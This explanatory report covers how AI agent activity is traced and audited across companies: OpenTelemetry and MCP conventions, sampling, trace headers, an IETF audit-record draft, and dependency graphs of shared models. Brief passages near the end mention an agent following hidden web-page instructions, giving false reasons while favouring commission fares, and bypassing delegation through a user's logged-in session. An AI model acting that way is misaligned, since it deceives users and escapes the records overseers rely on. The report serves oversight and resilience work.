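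Spans 3 and 5 show different responding models because HostCo switched to a newer version of atlas-3 between the two calls. The agency requested plain atlas-3 both times, so a record of only the requested models would not show the change. Someone investigating a strange choice of fare would want to know that the model had changed.

The trace covers only the agency's own systems. Span 4 has no child spans, although the fare-search company may have used its own model to answer. That company's spans go to its own monitoring system, and the agency cannot see them unless the two companies agree to join their records.

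### Calls made through the Model Context Protocol

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has its own set of conventions. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists four fields:

- `mcp.method.name`, the type of message
- `mcp.resource.uri`, the address of a file or database that the agent reads
- `mcp.protocol.version`
- `mcp.session.id`

The tool's name goes in the general field `gen_ai.tool.name`. If the booking agency's fare search used MCP, span 4 would also have `mcp.method.name = tools/call`. Counting these spans shows how often agents use a tool. The value `tools/list` shows only that an agent asked which tools a server offers, so counting all MCP spans together would overstate how much agents depend on the tools.

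The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made tool calls easier to trace. It standardized the names of the fields that carry the trace identifier, so a trace can follow a tool call from the agent's software to the MCP server and on to whatever that server calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Several tools already worked this way, but the proposal for the change warned that without a written rule, developers might choose different names and break the traces. The revision also deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry instead.

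The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, so `mcp.session.id` is unused under the new version. Analysts will have to group calls by trace or conversation instead.

Some information about dependence is now available even without tracing. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that, under the new rules, a request sent over the web must give the method and the tool's name in its headers. A company's gateway can then count calls to each tool without opening the messages. Each request also carries the name and version of the software that sent it, so a tool provider can see which programs rely on it most, but the sender supplies that name and it could be false.

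Soria Parra and Delimarsky, who lead MCP's development, say its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. The number of users is hard to infer from this, since one company's automated systems can download the same kit thousands of times. But the figure suggests that a fixed way of tracing MCP calls could reach a large share of agents fairly quickly.

Traces of MCP calls are weak evidence of how often tools fail. A failed tool can return a normal response with an error flag inside it, and OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, warns that the protocol's message layer does not report such failures. A bug report on GitHub describes a related fault in one MCP library, which closed the caller's span before the code detected the failure. A fare search that failed once in every twenty calls could therefore show no errors in the agency's traces. Error counts are best treated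 as a minimum.

### Fields that can mislead

The provider field in the booking trace wrongly contains `openai`. HostCo served the model, and OpenAI had no part in the booking. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a warning that the value "may differ from the actual model provider". Many hosting companies copy OpenAI's interface so that customers can keep using OpenAI's client software, and tracing code attached to that software may be unable to identify the provider. The conventions suggest checking the model names and the server address.

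This matters for studies of shared dependence. If a regulator collected traces from a thousand companies and counted only the provider field, it would overstate the dependence on OpenAI and might never notice HostCo. The provider field would also be the easiest to count, because it is one of the two fields that every model span must have.

A trace also may not show which base model a custom model came from. Suppose the agency fine-tunes atlas-3 on its past bookings. The conventions recommend giving the result a more specific name than the base model's, such as `agency-fares-v4`. That helps the agency's engineers tell the two apart, but none of the fields for a model call records the base model, so ten companies that have each fine-tuned atlas-3 could appear to use ten unrelated models. A regulator would have to ask the companies or consult their agent cards to find out that one flaw in atlas-3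 could affect them all.

Agent identifiers are also only locally useful. The conventions describe `gen_ai.agent.id` as the agent's unique identifier, but do not define a shared numbering scheme or a way to verify the value. Two agencies could both have an `agent_41`, and one agency could give the same agent different identifiers in different systems. The identifiers are labels for a company's own engineers, unlike the signed identifiers that let a website check who sent a request.

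The opt-in fields are off by default, so the agency's trace would show that the model received perhaps 1,800 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) and replied with 200. It would not show whether the order asked for a cheap seat, so it could not settle the refund dispute. Companies have good reason to leave these fields off, since prompts often contain personal information.

Tool definitions are opt-in too, because they can be very long. A default trace therefore shows which tools the agent used but not the others it could have used. An analyst who wants to know whether the agent had a backup fare-search tool might have to wait until the main one fails.

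### Sampling

Storing every trace can be expensive, so some companies keep only a sample. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods. In head sampling, the choice to keep or discard a trace is made near the start of a request, usually with a calculation on the trace identifier that keeps a fixed share of traces, such as 5%. In tail sampling, the choice is made after most or all of the spans have arrived, so a company can keep every trace that contains an error.

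A small sample is enough for common dependencies. If the agency keeps 1% of its 20,000 daily traces, it will have about 200 a day. Multiplying the number of these that use the fare search by 100 typically gives a total within about 7% of the true one.

Rare dependencies are easier to miss. Suppose the agent uses a backup payment company for one booking in 10,000, which is twice a day. Over 30 days it would make 60 such bookings, and the chance that a 1% sample contains none of them is 0.99^60, or about 55%. The dependency graph would then probably omit the backup company, which becomes crucial when the main one fails.

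Tail sampling distorts proportions. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 bookings run into an error, and the agency keeps all of those traces but only 1% of the others. Traces with errors would then make up about two-thirds of the stored traces (400 out of 596), although only 2% of bookings had errors. An analyst can correct for this only if the agency discloses what share of each group it kept.

Sampling is probably a smaller problem for agents than these examples suggest. The software keeps every trace by default, according to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, and MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against sampling language model and agent calls at all. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies consider sampling once they produce 1,000 or more traces per second, whereas the agency produces one about every four seconds. Even at 1,000 per second, a 1% sample would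 contain 864,000 traces a day, and a dependency that occurs in one task out of 10,000 would appear in about 86 of them.

The risk is greater at a smaller company that keeps only a small sample of its traces to save money. It could avoid most of the damage by counting its calls to each model and tool before it discards any traces.

### Whether the conventions are finished

Reports conflict on whether the conventions for generative AI are stable, meaning developers can rely on the names staying the same. Business Tech Navigator, a news site, reported that the working group had released a stable specification, apparently in June 2026. OpenObserve describes the core fields, such as the name of the requested model, as "Stable / Release Candidate".

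OpenTelemetry's own pages do not support either account. In April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* had the status Development, as did every field beginning with `gen_ai` in the tables for agents and models. The stable fields in those tables were general ones that OpenTelemetry uses for all kinds of software, such as `server.address`.

The project then moved the conventions for generative AI and MCP to a separate repository so that they could develop at their own pace. The repository dates from 5 May, according to ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that on 21 August the repository still marked the conventions as Development and had no official release, which is hard to reconcile with a stable release in June. The conventions were therefore almost certainly unfinished in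 late August. The project could have released a version since, although in late November OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, gave only the new location.

Because the conventions are unfinished, two companies could both follow them and still send a regulator different field names. OpenTelemetry asks developers whose tracing code follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old fields by default, and to produce the newest ones only when a user switches them on. Greptime considers the core concepts settled, which would make it tedious but possible to translate between versions and combine the records.

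A stable version could be a long way off, and in May 2026 Greptime found no public timetable for one. Duggan complains in *OTel Isn't Going Well (And I Made A Spreadsheet About It)* (2026) that discussions of OpenTelemetry's conventions drag on and that support for some programming languages lags years behind others. Duggan has long urged teams to adopt OpenTelemetry and often hears them ask why it still seems incomplete.

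### Who already uses the conventions

Software companies are already adopting the conventions, which do not yet have a stable version. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* tells customers to follow them so that they can view their agents' work on a timeline. Koog, a toolkit for building agents, has adopted the MCP fields in *McpAttributes*, and pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) documents similar support in Docker's agent software. In January 2026, developers began aligning the official C# kit for MCP with the conventions, according to *Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions* (2026) on GitHub.

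A company that claims to follow the conventions may still produce records with gaps, because support for them can be partial. Koog's documentation lists tracing resources and prompts as work still to do, so a Koog trace could miss the files and databases that an agent reads through MCP. According to a report on GitHub, OpenTelemetry's own tracing code for OpenAI's agent framework labelled some MCP operations "unknown".

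Some frameworks come with tracing code, while others need a separate add-on. Writing this code takes a lot of work because engineers must find suitable places for it in the framework, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the results, and repeat some of this whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to hand much of this work to a team of AI agents, with engineers reviewing their plans and code. If the attempt succeeds, tracing could keep up better with new frameworks.

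Operators can also trace software without changing its source code. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of a tool that does this with eBPF, a feature of the Linux operating system that lets small programs observe other software as it runs. The tool records how often services call one another, how long the calls take and which ones fail. The booking agency could use it to find out which services its agent depends on, but only if it ran the agent on its own Linux machines. If it rented a finished agent from another company, it would have to ask that company for the traces.

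## Can records be joined when work passes between organisations?

A trace can follow a booking from the agency to the airline only if both companies record the work under the same identifier and someone later combines their spans. A web standard that already lets one company pass the identifier to another helps engineers find faults, but it gives no evidence of who asked for what. The flight-booking example comes from a draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, which proposes fuller records that companies could use to settle disputes with each other.

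### The traceparent header

The existing standard, *Trace Context* (2019) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines two headers that a program can send with a request. The `traceparent` header identifies the request in a common format, and `tracestate` can hold extra details in a format specific to a vendor's tracing tool.

An online tutorial, awesome-everything's *traceparent and tracestate*, gives this example of a complete `traceparent` header, which is 55 characters long:

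`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Part | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace identifier | `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736` | The trace that the request belongs to |
| Parent identifier | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The caller's span for this request |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded this request |

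Companies don't need to agree on a numbering scheme. *Trace Context Level 3*, a draft of a later version of the standard, recommends generating at least the last seven bytes of the trace identifier at random, so two companies are very unlikely to generate the same identifier.

Suppose the booking agency's agent orders a ticket from the airline and sends the header above with the order. The airline's tracing library first checks the header and must ignore it if the trace identifier is all zeros or contains characters that the standard forbids. Otherwise the airline can continue the trace as another program inside the agency would, with the agency's span `00f067aa0ba902b7` as the parent of its own first span. When the airline's agent then calls the seat-reservation system, it sends the same trace identifier but replaces the agency's span identifier with its own. The two companies' spans would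 form a single tree if somebody put them in one database.

### Why traces stop at a company's edge

The airline may start a new trace instead. According to the documentation of one tracing library, *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, the airline's library must do this if it cannot read the header's version number. A company can also do this deliberately where requests enter its network, so that outsiders cannot choose the identifiers in its records. Unless the airline saves the old identifier, nothing connects its spans to the agency's.

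The agency might also remove the header before the order leaves its network. The IETF's *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), a draft about managing network equipment, warns that these headers make it easier to track requests and their effects on other systems. A company may not want its suppliers to know that much about its operations.

The header doesn't prove who sent it, even if it arrives intact. It contains no signature, so somebody who learned a trace identifier could attach it to an unrelated order. *Trace Context* makes the flags only recommendations, citing trust and abuse, bugs in the caller's software, and differences in load between the two services. If the airline had to store every request whose sender set the flag to `01`, anybody could fill its storage. An agent that signs its requests could include the header in the signature, but Web Bot Auth does not require this.

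The companies also store their spans separately, and the user who wants a refund cannot search either company's records. If each company keeps a tenth of its traces and chooses them independently, both will keep their part of the trace for only one booking in a hundred. The agency can prevent this by using the flag to tell the airline which traces it is keeping, but the airline may be handling too much traffic to keep the same ones.

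Even a perfectly joined trace would leave out much of what matters in a dispute, such as the user's instructions and each agent's authority. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a request for an IETF meeting on the subject, argues that logs, tracing systems and authorisation systems each capture part of what happens but offer no common way to connect the parts.

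### Separate records with a shared context

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every participant record its own behaviour, so that no central observer has to watch the whole task. Their September 2026 draft has four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, as well as conversations between agents.
- **Action records** describe calls to tools and services at the point where they take effect.
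- **Delegation records** show who gave authority to whom, what it covers and any limits on its use.
- **Authorisation transition records** show changes in what an agent may do, such as a user's approval or the expiry of a permission.

Authorisation records have their own type because an agent's permissions can change during a task. A purchasing agent might run for weeks while its owner approves some orders and the company changes its policy. An auditor could replay the authorisation records to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. The architecture is for investigations after the event and does not cover using the records to stop an agent while it works.

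An audit context travels with each request and connects the records. It contains a trace identifier, a reference to the previous event, the party acting, the party it acts for and the delegation chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz think W3C's format could be a starting point, but it would need extra fields for identity, delegation and authorisation. The context could travel in new headers, such as `Audit-Trace-ID` and `Audit-On-Behalf-Of`, or inside the access token that the agent presents to a service. The token seems the better choice when the companies involved don't know each other well, because its issuer normally signs it.

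### The flight booking as audit records

The draft's sample records concern an agent that adds an event to a user's calendar. The table below applies their fields to the flight booking. The draft describes interaction records but has no sample of one, so the interaction rows follow that description. All field names are provisional. Every record also has `trace_id = trace-abc`.

| Record | Made by | `parent_id` | Main contents |
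|---|---|---|---|
| `int-001`, interaction | User's app | None | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| `auth-001`, authorisation transition | User's app | `int-001` | `previous_state`: `flight.search`; `new_state`: `flight.search`, `flight.book`; `trigger`: `user_approval` |
| `del-001`, delegation | User's agent | `auth-001` | `delegator`: `agent-42`; `delegatee`: `agency-agent`; `scope`: `flight.book`; `constraints`: economy class, expires at 10:30 |
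| `int-002`, interaction | User's agent | `del-001` | The agent asks the agency for the cheapest economy fare |
| `del-002`, delegation | Agency's agent | `int-002` | `delegator`: `agency-agent`; `delegatee`: `airline-agent`; `scope`: `flight.book`; `constraints`: expires at 10:30 |
| `int-003`, interaction | Agency's agent | `del-002` | The agent orders a seat without mentioning price or class |
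| `act-001`, action | Airline | `int-003` | `operation`: `issue_ticket`; `on_behalf_of`: `user-123`; `delegation_chain`: `user-123`, `agent-42`, `agency-agent`, `airline-agent` |

An auditor would start with the ticket, `act-001`, and follow the parent identifiers back to the user's request. The limit to economy class appears in `del-001` but not in `del-002` or the agency's order. The agency's agent therefore did not pass on the instruction, and the user has good grounds for seeking the refund from the agency.

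This works only because the user's agent wrote the limit down. The permission `flight.book` allows both business-class and economy tickets, and the only constraint in the draft's sample is an expiry time. If agents recorded only the permission and an expiry time, the auditor would have to rely on the conversations, which are the most private part of the record.

Under the draft's rules, each party may add itself to the delegation chain but may not remove or reorder the parties before it. The draft defines a cryptographic version of the chain, carried inside the access token, and a plain-list version for headers and records. On its own, the plain list is no more reliable than the company that wrote it. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave how to check one version against the other to future work.

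The draft is also unclear about who should write the action records. One passage assigns them to the agent, while others describe a record made where the call takes effect, in this case by the airline. The airline's record would be better evidence, since the auditor is investigating the agent's behaviour. The draft's sample record names the agent that acted but has no field for who wrote it, although the plan for a final format distinguishes the two.

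None of the sample records has a field for the model. Joined audit records would show that the agency depends on the airline, but not that their agents run on the same model. OpenTelemetry's spans can show this, and they would be easier to combine with the audit records if both used the same trace identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz say the relationship between the two systems still has to be worked out.

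### Other drafts on delegation between companies

By the time an audit trail showed that the agency's agent had dropped the economy limit, the airline would already have issued the ticket. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out requirements that could stop such an order before the ticket is issued. Each delegation may only narrow the previous party's authority, and the service at the end of the chain must be able to check this for itself. The airline could then compare the two delegations, see that the second allows more than the first, and refuse the order.

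Reece also requires that the airline be able to make this check without contacting the company where the chain began. Contacting that company for every order would be slow, would show it where its agent is active, and would make the airline depend on its servers. If many airlines relied on the same checking service, an outage there could halt orders from otherwise unrelated agents.

Software can fetch an unfamiliar company's keys automatically, but this does not establish that the keys belong to the real company. Reece concludes that somebody has to connect the keys to the company at first contact, though later dealings can build on that connection. A separate proposal from March 2026, IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), would add a `delegation_chain` field to access tokens.

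Reece's document contains only requirements. Eight of the ten are mandatory, and joinable audit records are one of the two that are only recommended. Reece finds no widely deployed system that meets all ten between companies.

### Remote attestation and separate storage

A signature on a record shows who signed it, but the signer's software could have been altered to leave things out. Remote attestation provides evidence about the machine and software that produced the record. The IETF's architecture for it, called RATS, works roughly like this:

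1. A protected part of the machine computes a fingerprint of the running software and its settings, and signs it.
2. A verifier, which can be a separate company, compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions.
3. The verifier signs a statement of the result, and the record includes or points to that statement.

If the agency altered its recording software to omit the class of each ticket, the fingerprint would change and the verifier could report it. Kühlewind and Birkholz make attestation optional and allow weaker forms, including a company's own signed statement. They suggest a record could note when such evidence is missing.

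A signed agent card may name a different model from the one in use, and attestation could help with this. If the agency runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, on its own machines, the fingerprint could cover the model file as well as the agent's software. If another company serves the model, that company would have to provide its own attestation, because attestation from the agency's machines cannot cover it. In either case, approved software can still make a bad choice or follow hidden instructions on a web page.

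The draft also separates the agent from the audit store, which keeps its records. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry, but not proof that a third party has to accept. If the agency held the only copy of `del-002`, it could add the missing economy limit after the customer complained. An independent store would make this harder. A public log could also issue a receipt showing that the record existed in a certain form at a certain time.

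Even then, the draft treats the audit store as only partly trustworthy, so auditors would compare its records with those of the services the agent called. The draft also offers a simpler arrangement, in which each company runs its own store and sends copies to the company it is dealing with, over the connection they already have. The airline would then hold a copy of the agency's records, so the agency could not rewrite them alone, though the two companies could do so together. This arrangement would probably be easier to introduce, because nobody would have to choose or pay for an outside record keeper.

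### What the architecture cannot solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that a service may refuse to record what happened. If the airline kept no records, the last record would be the agency's order, which would be enough to show the agency's mistake in this example. But if the agency had passed on the instructions correctly and the airline had ignored them, the user would have only the agency's claim that the airline was at fault.

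The system would also fail if all the operators, including the companies running the audit services, colluded to record the same false story, because it relies on independent records contradicting a false one.

The draft also does not address model alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals people intend. An agent might stay within its permissions but favour fares that earn its operator a commission. Accurate records would show which tickets it bought and perhaps the reasons it gave, but those reasons might not be the real ones.

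Agents can also bypass delegation. Reece points out that an agent may have access to the user's own credentials or logged-in session. If it buys the ticket that way, the airline sees an ordinary customer. Valid delegation records elsewhere do not show that the agent acted under them.

This may be common in online shopping. Sweeney (2026), an engineer, told Kühlewind and Birkholz that their plan worked well for sites that use OAuth but left out many others. Some shops recognise a customer only by a session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in. Sweeney asked for evidence of an agent's actions that does not depend on the site using OAuth, and for guidance on chains in which some links use cookies or passwords for software. Sweeney has a commercial interest in the problem, because the engineer's company is developing a product for agents' credentials, but the September draft still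 bases authority and delegation on OAuth.

### The proposal's progress at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted the first version of their draft in May 2026 and immediately asked for comments on forming an IETF working group, the kind that develops standards. Thomas Fossati, an engineer at Linaro, replied on 20 May that there was "quite a lot of overlap" with at least four existing groups: WIMSE, OAuth, RATS and SCITT, which works on transparency logs. Fossati considered the overlap both good and bad, and suggested telling those groups about the plan.

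Birkholz responded the same day by sending the proposed charter to the RATS group and explaining that the work would use what RATS had built (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz also told the OAuth group that their work would probably depend on its standards for authorisation and delegation. The draft's stated aim is now to combine existing standards without redefining them.

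This is a reasonable answer to the worry about duplication. The only entirely new item in the request for a meeting was a data model for the records, and the rest was additions to existing standards or rules for using them. But depending on other documents could cause delays, because ten of the fifteen normative (essential) references in the September draft were themselves unfinished drafts.

Kühlewind filed the request on 22 May for a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason. The overlap may have counted against it, but there is no direct evidence for that. The IETF did hold a session in July on a related proposal for communication between agents, according to IETF minutes (2026).

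The auditing proposal got its session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. Flanagan lists it among the week's discussions of agent identity. The IETF's agenda set aside 90 minutes, 30 of them for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of proposed solutions. Kühlewind was to explain the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Other speakers were to cover consumers, companies that set up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text.

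No minutes or decision on a working group appear to have been public by early December 2026. The charter Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed in May would have the group define an architecture, record formats and additions to existing protocols, and publish advice on using them. It excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks. Such a group could make companies' records compatible but would not require any company to keep them.

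## What would joined records reveal about dependence on shared models and tools?

If companies kept compatible records and a regulator had permission to combine them, the regulator could turn the spans into a dependency graph and count how many tasks rely on each model or tool, including tasks whose agents never call it directly. The calculation is easy, but complete records are much harder to get, even for a company that traces only its own software.

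### From spans to a dependency graph

An analyst can turn joined traces into a graph in four steps:

1. Name both ends of each call. The caller is the agent or tool that made the call, and the callee is the model or tool that answered.
2. Combine all the calls with the same caller and callee into one arrow.
3. Count the calls behind each arrow and the tasks they came from. In the booking trace, the agent called atlas-3 twice, so that arrow would have two calls but only one task.
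4. Start at each agent and follow the arrows for two steps or more, listing every component they lead to. If the arrows form a loop, stop on reaching a component that is already on the list.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has published traces of its ordinary software that are nearly ready for the second step. Each record names the calling service, the service that answered and the interface used, according to *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024).

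The analyst can then calculate two measures of exposure to a component:

- **Direct exposure** = (tasks in which the agent itself calls the component) ÷ (all tasks)
- **Total exposure** = (tasks in which a path of one or more calls leads from the agent to the component) ÷ (all tasks)

Both measures count tasks instead of calls, because an agent might call a model forty times to book one flight, and a model failure would affect only that one booking. Total exposure is never lower than direct exposure, and the difference is dependence that the agent's operator may not know about.

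*Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on managing an inventory of agents, follows paths in a similar way to calculate risk scores. It applies a 15-point penalty to any agent that relies on a failed one, however many steps separate them. Because the penalty is fixed, counting tasks is a better way to distinguish an agent that needs the failed component once a month from one that needs it for every task.

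Total exposure can be calculated exactly only if the records are joined task by task. Suppose 500 of a company's 1,000 tasks call a search tool. The tool's provider reports that it received 1,000 requests from all its customers and used model A for half of them. The graph has a path from the company to model A, but anywhere from 0 to 500 of the company's tasks could have used the model through the tool. A shared trace identifier would make it possible to count them.

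### Six companies and two models

Suppose six companies each run 1,000 agent tasks a day. Three call model A and three call model B. Two of the companies that use model B also use a search tool on every task, and that tool calls model A.

| Companies | Tasks per day | Components the agents call | Path to model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3,000 | Model A | Direct |
| 4 and 5 | 2,000 | Model B and the search tool | Through the search tool |
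| 6 | 1,000 | Model B | None |

Direct exposure to model A is 3,000 of 6,000 tasks, or 50%, while total exposure is 5,000, or 83%. For model B, both measures are 50%. Measuring only direct exposure would make the market look evenly split between two suppliers and miss the 2,000 tasks that rely on model A indirectly.

Companies 4 and 5 may have chosen model B to avoid model A's outages. If each model is down on one day in a hundred, independently of the other, and the agents can't work without the search tool, both companies will lose about two days in a hundred (1 − 0.99² = 1.99%), while company 6 will lose only one. On the extra day, companies 4 and 5's traces would show that the search tool had failed, but not why.

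None of the companies could work this out alone. Model A's supplier knows that the tool's provider sends it 2,000 requests a day, but not whose tasks those requests serve. The tool's provider knows its customers but not which models their agents use. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes this problem among British financial firms that build on the same few models. The search tool's records matter most because without them the regulator's estimate would stay at 50%.

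### What call records leave out

If model A failed, fewer than 83% of tasks might stop. The search tool might be able to switch to model B, in which case only the 3,000 tasks that call model A directly would be at risk. The graph would need an extra field, perhaps called `fallback.target`, to name the component that an agent or tool would use instead. (This name and the others below are only illustrations.)

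Customers of OpenRouter, a model router that passes requests on to models from many suppliers, can switch models by editing one string of text, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Even so, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the average account used its most-used model for about 79% of its tokens.

A fallback may also work badly in the middle of a task. *ContinuityBench* (2026) explains that services such as OpenRouter, LiteLLM and Portkey treat each request separately. If the failed provider was storing the conversation, the replacement model receives only the latest message. A booking agent could then lose the customer's budget and dates. The fallback field should also record whether the conversation carries over and when the company last tested the switch.

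Some calls matter less than others. The search tool might find the flights, or it might only add photographs of the destination. A `criticality` field could record whether the task would fail without the call, give a worse result, or be unaffected. Companies might fill this in carelessly, but an analyst could check their entries by finding traces in which the call failed and counting how many of those tasks still finished.

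Models A and B might also be fine-tuned versions of the same open-weight model. A flaw in that model could then affect all 6,000 tasks, even though an outage at one supplier would leave the other running. As with atlas-3, the standard fields would not show the shared origin, but a `base_model` field would. A fingerprint of the model file would be harder to fake, but it would match only identical copies, because fine-tuning changes the file.

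Ordinary traces also show little about how agents behave when many hit errors at once. *FailureAtlas* (2026) simulated an outage at a model provider that 100 agents were using. All 100 retried at the same moments, using up the provider's request limit each time and keeping it from recovering. Agents can avoid this by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay. A `retry_policy` field could record whether an agent does this.

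Fallbacks can cause similar trouble. In the six-company example, model B normally handles 3,000 tasks a day. If model A failed and everyone who used it switched to model B, model B would also have to handle 3,000 tasks from companies 1, 2 and 3 and 2,000 requests from the search tool. Its total load would be well over double the usual. The companies' fallback plans could fail together even if each plan was sensible on its own. A field for the fallback's spare capacity would help, but only a joint test would show whether the plans work.

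### What tracing has found in ordinary software

Large websites usually consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call each other over a network. Engineers were tracing these calls long before AI agents became common. Studies at Alibaba and Meta are the best evidence that call records can reveal dependence in very large systems, though each study covers only one company's software.

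*Characterizing Microservice Dependency and Performance* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2021) built call graphs from traces at Alibaba and compared them with the graphs of ordinary data-processing jobs. Alibaba published 12 hours of the data, about 20 million traces, but many of them do not follow its own specification, so a careless analyst could infer false dependencies from them. Using other Alibaba data, *Complexity at Scale* (2025) added up the calls that each microservice received over 14 days and found the distribution extremely uneven. A regulator would want to detect the same kind of concentration among agents.

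*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) examines Meta's services over 22 months. On the last day, 21 December 2022, Meta had 18,500 active services running as more than 12 million copies. The researchers built a graph from logs that cover every service, because Meta's traces are only a sample, and drew an arrow between any two services that had communicated at least once. This gave 393,622 arrows, though the paper's summary of its findings gives a lower figure, over 180,000.

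In the graph, a typical service had four callers, but a vault that stores passwords and other credentials had 14,084, equal to 76% of the number of services. A similar graph for agents could show that most of them depend on the same obscure tool.

That 76% depends heavily on what counts as a service. Meta's platform for running machine-learning models gave each internal customer's model its own service name, ending in a random number. On an average day, these names made up 60% of the services observed. Without this platform and another that distorted the numbers, 7,400 services remained, and the most-called one had 2,968 callers, or 40% of that total. Other large systems, such as databases, each appeared as a single service.

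Agent records could understate or overstate how much agents depend on the same supplier. A hosting company that gave every customer a separate address might look like thousands of unrelated suppliers, and a router that passes requests to hundreds of models might look like a single supplier. An analyst would need a list of which names belong to which company. Huye and colleagues found no systematic way to identify such cases even inside Meta, where they could ask the engineers.

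The team also examined 6.5 million traces from one day, covering advertising, notifications and the ranking of posts. Many paths ended early because Meta had capped the data, lost some records or never added tracing code to a service. The deeper parts of a trace were more likely to be missing. In the ranking traces, 80% of the paths that reached the third level ended there at a service the researchers could not identify, though most ranking traces were too shallow to be affected.

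Losses like these would mostly affect total exposure, which depends on the deeper steps. Meta counts the service where a trace starts as the first level, so the search tool's call to model A would be at the third level. If a regulator could identify the model in only 20% of those calls, it would find 400 of the 2,000 indirect tasks and put total exposure at 57% instead of 83%. It would still discover that the search tool uses model A, and could then ask the tool's provider how often it does.

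An analyst could also fill some gaps by looking at complete traces. Huye and colleagues found that 72% to 82% of the callers they studied, depending on the type of trace, each called one particular set of services more than half the time. Agents are probably less regular, since a model chooses their next step.

The graph would also need frequent updates. Over the 22 months, 180,000 new service names appeared at Meta, and about 90% of them later disappeared. The machine-learning platform caused most of this turnover.

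### What studies have mapped of real agent activity

Nobody has published a joined graph of agents across many companies, but studies from 2025 and 2026 have mapped parts of one. The parts each study could map depended on whose records it used.

| Records | Part of the graph they show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tool catalogues and download counts | Tools, and roughly how popular each is | The agents and models that use them |
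| A model router's logs | Arrows from customers to models and the companies that host them | Use of models that bypasses the router |
| A model provider's logs | Arrows from customers to that provider's models, and the tool calls those models request | Other providers' models |
| An agent platform's logs | Whole tasks on that platform | Whatever the outside tools call in turn |
| Public documents | Business links between companies | How much each link matters |

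*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 public tools from 19,388 Model Context Protocol servers for the UK AI Security Institute. Official servers from companies such as PayPal and GitHub supplied about 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million recorded downloads, which suggests that use is concentrated. Downloads are a weak measure of dependence because agents may never call a server that somebody has installed. Download counts were also available for only 3,854 of the servers, and many remotely hosted tools need no download.

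Catalogues are better for noticing new dependence early. Stein found that the number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar also appeared months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. A regulator could use such signs to decide which companies to ask for call records.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the model router OpenRouter, without access to the prompts or answers. Each record listed the model and the company serving it, so the data avoids the confusion between model makers and hosts that can affect OpenTelemetry's provider field. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. The logs also show whether a request led to a tool call, but the study does not report which tools the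 models called.

OpenRouter's traffic has since grown to 164 trillion tokens a week, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Its customers may not be typical, since people who use a router presumably care more than most about being able to switch models. Aubakirova and colleagues also point out that many people run small models on their own machines, and OpenRouter doesn't record that use. The router is also a shared component, so an outage could cut customers off from every model they reach through it.

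Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models. Nearly half were for software engineering. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which calls belonged to the same session, so the sample can't show what share of tasks rely on a given tool. It also overrepresents agents that make many calls.

The study does show how a provider might estimate how important calls are without asking its customers. Anthropic had its model Claude judge each tool call from its context, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. But Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and it had complete sessions only for Claude Code, its own programming agent.

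A company that runs agents can use its logs to follow a task from beginning to end. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the structure of 1.42 million tasks from two weeks of records on a large platform for general-purpose agents. Four groups of models handled 88.58% of the 11.7 million model requests. The platform ran all its models itself, and all were open-weight, so an outage at an outside model company might not have affected it, but a flaw in one of those models could have.

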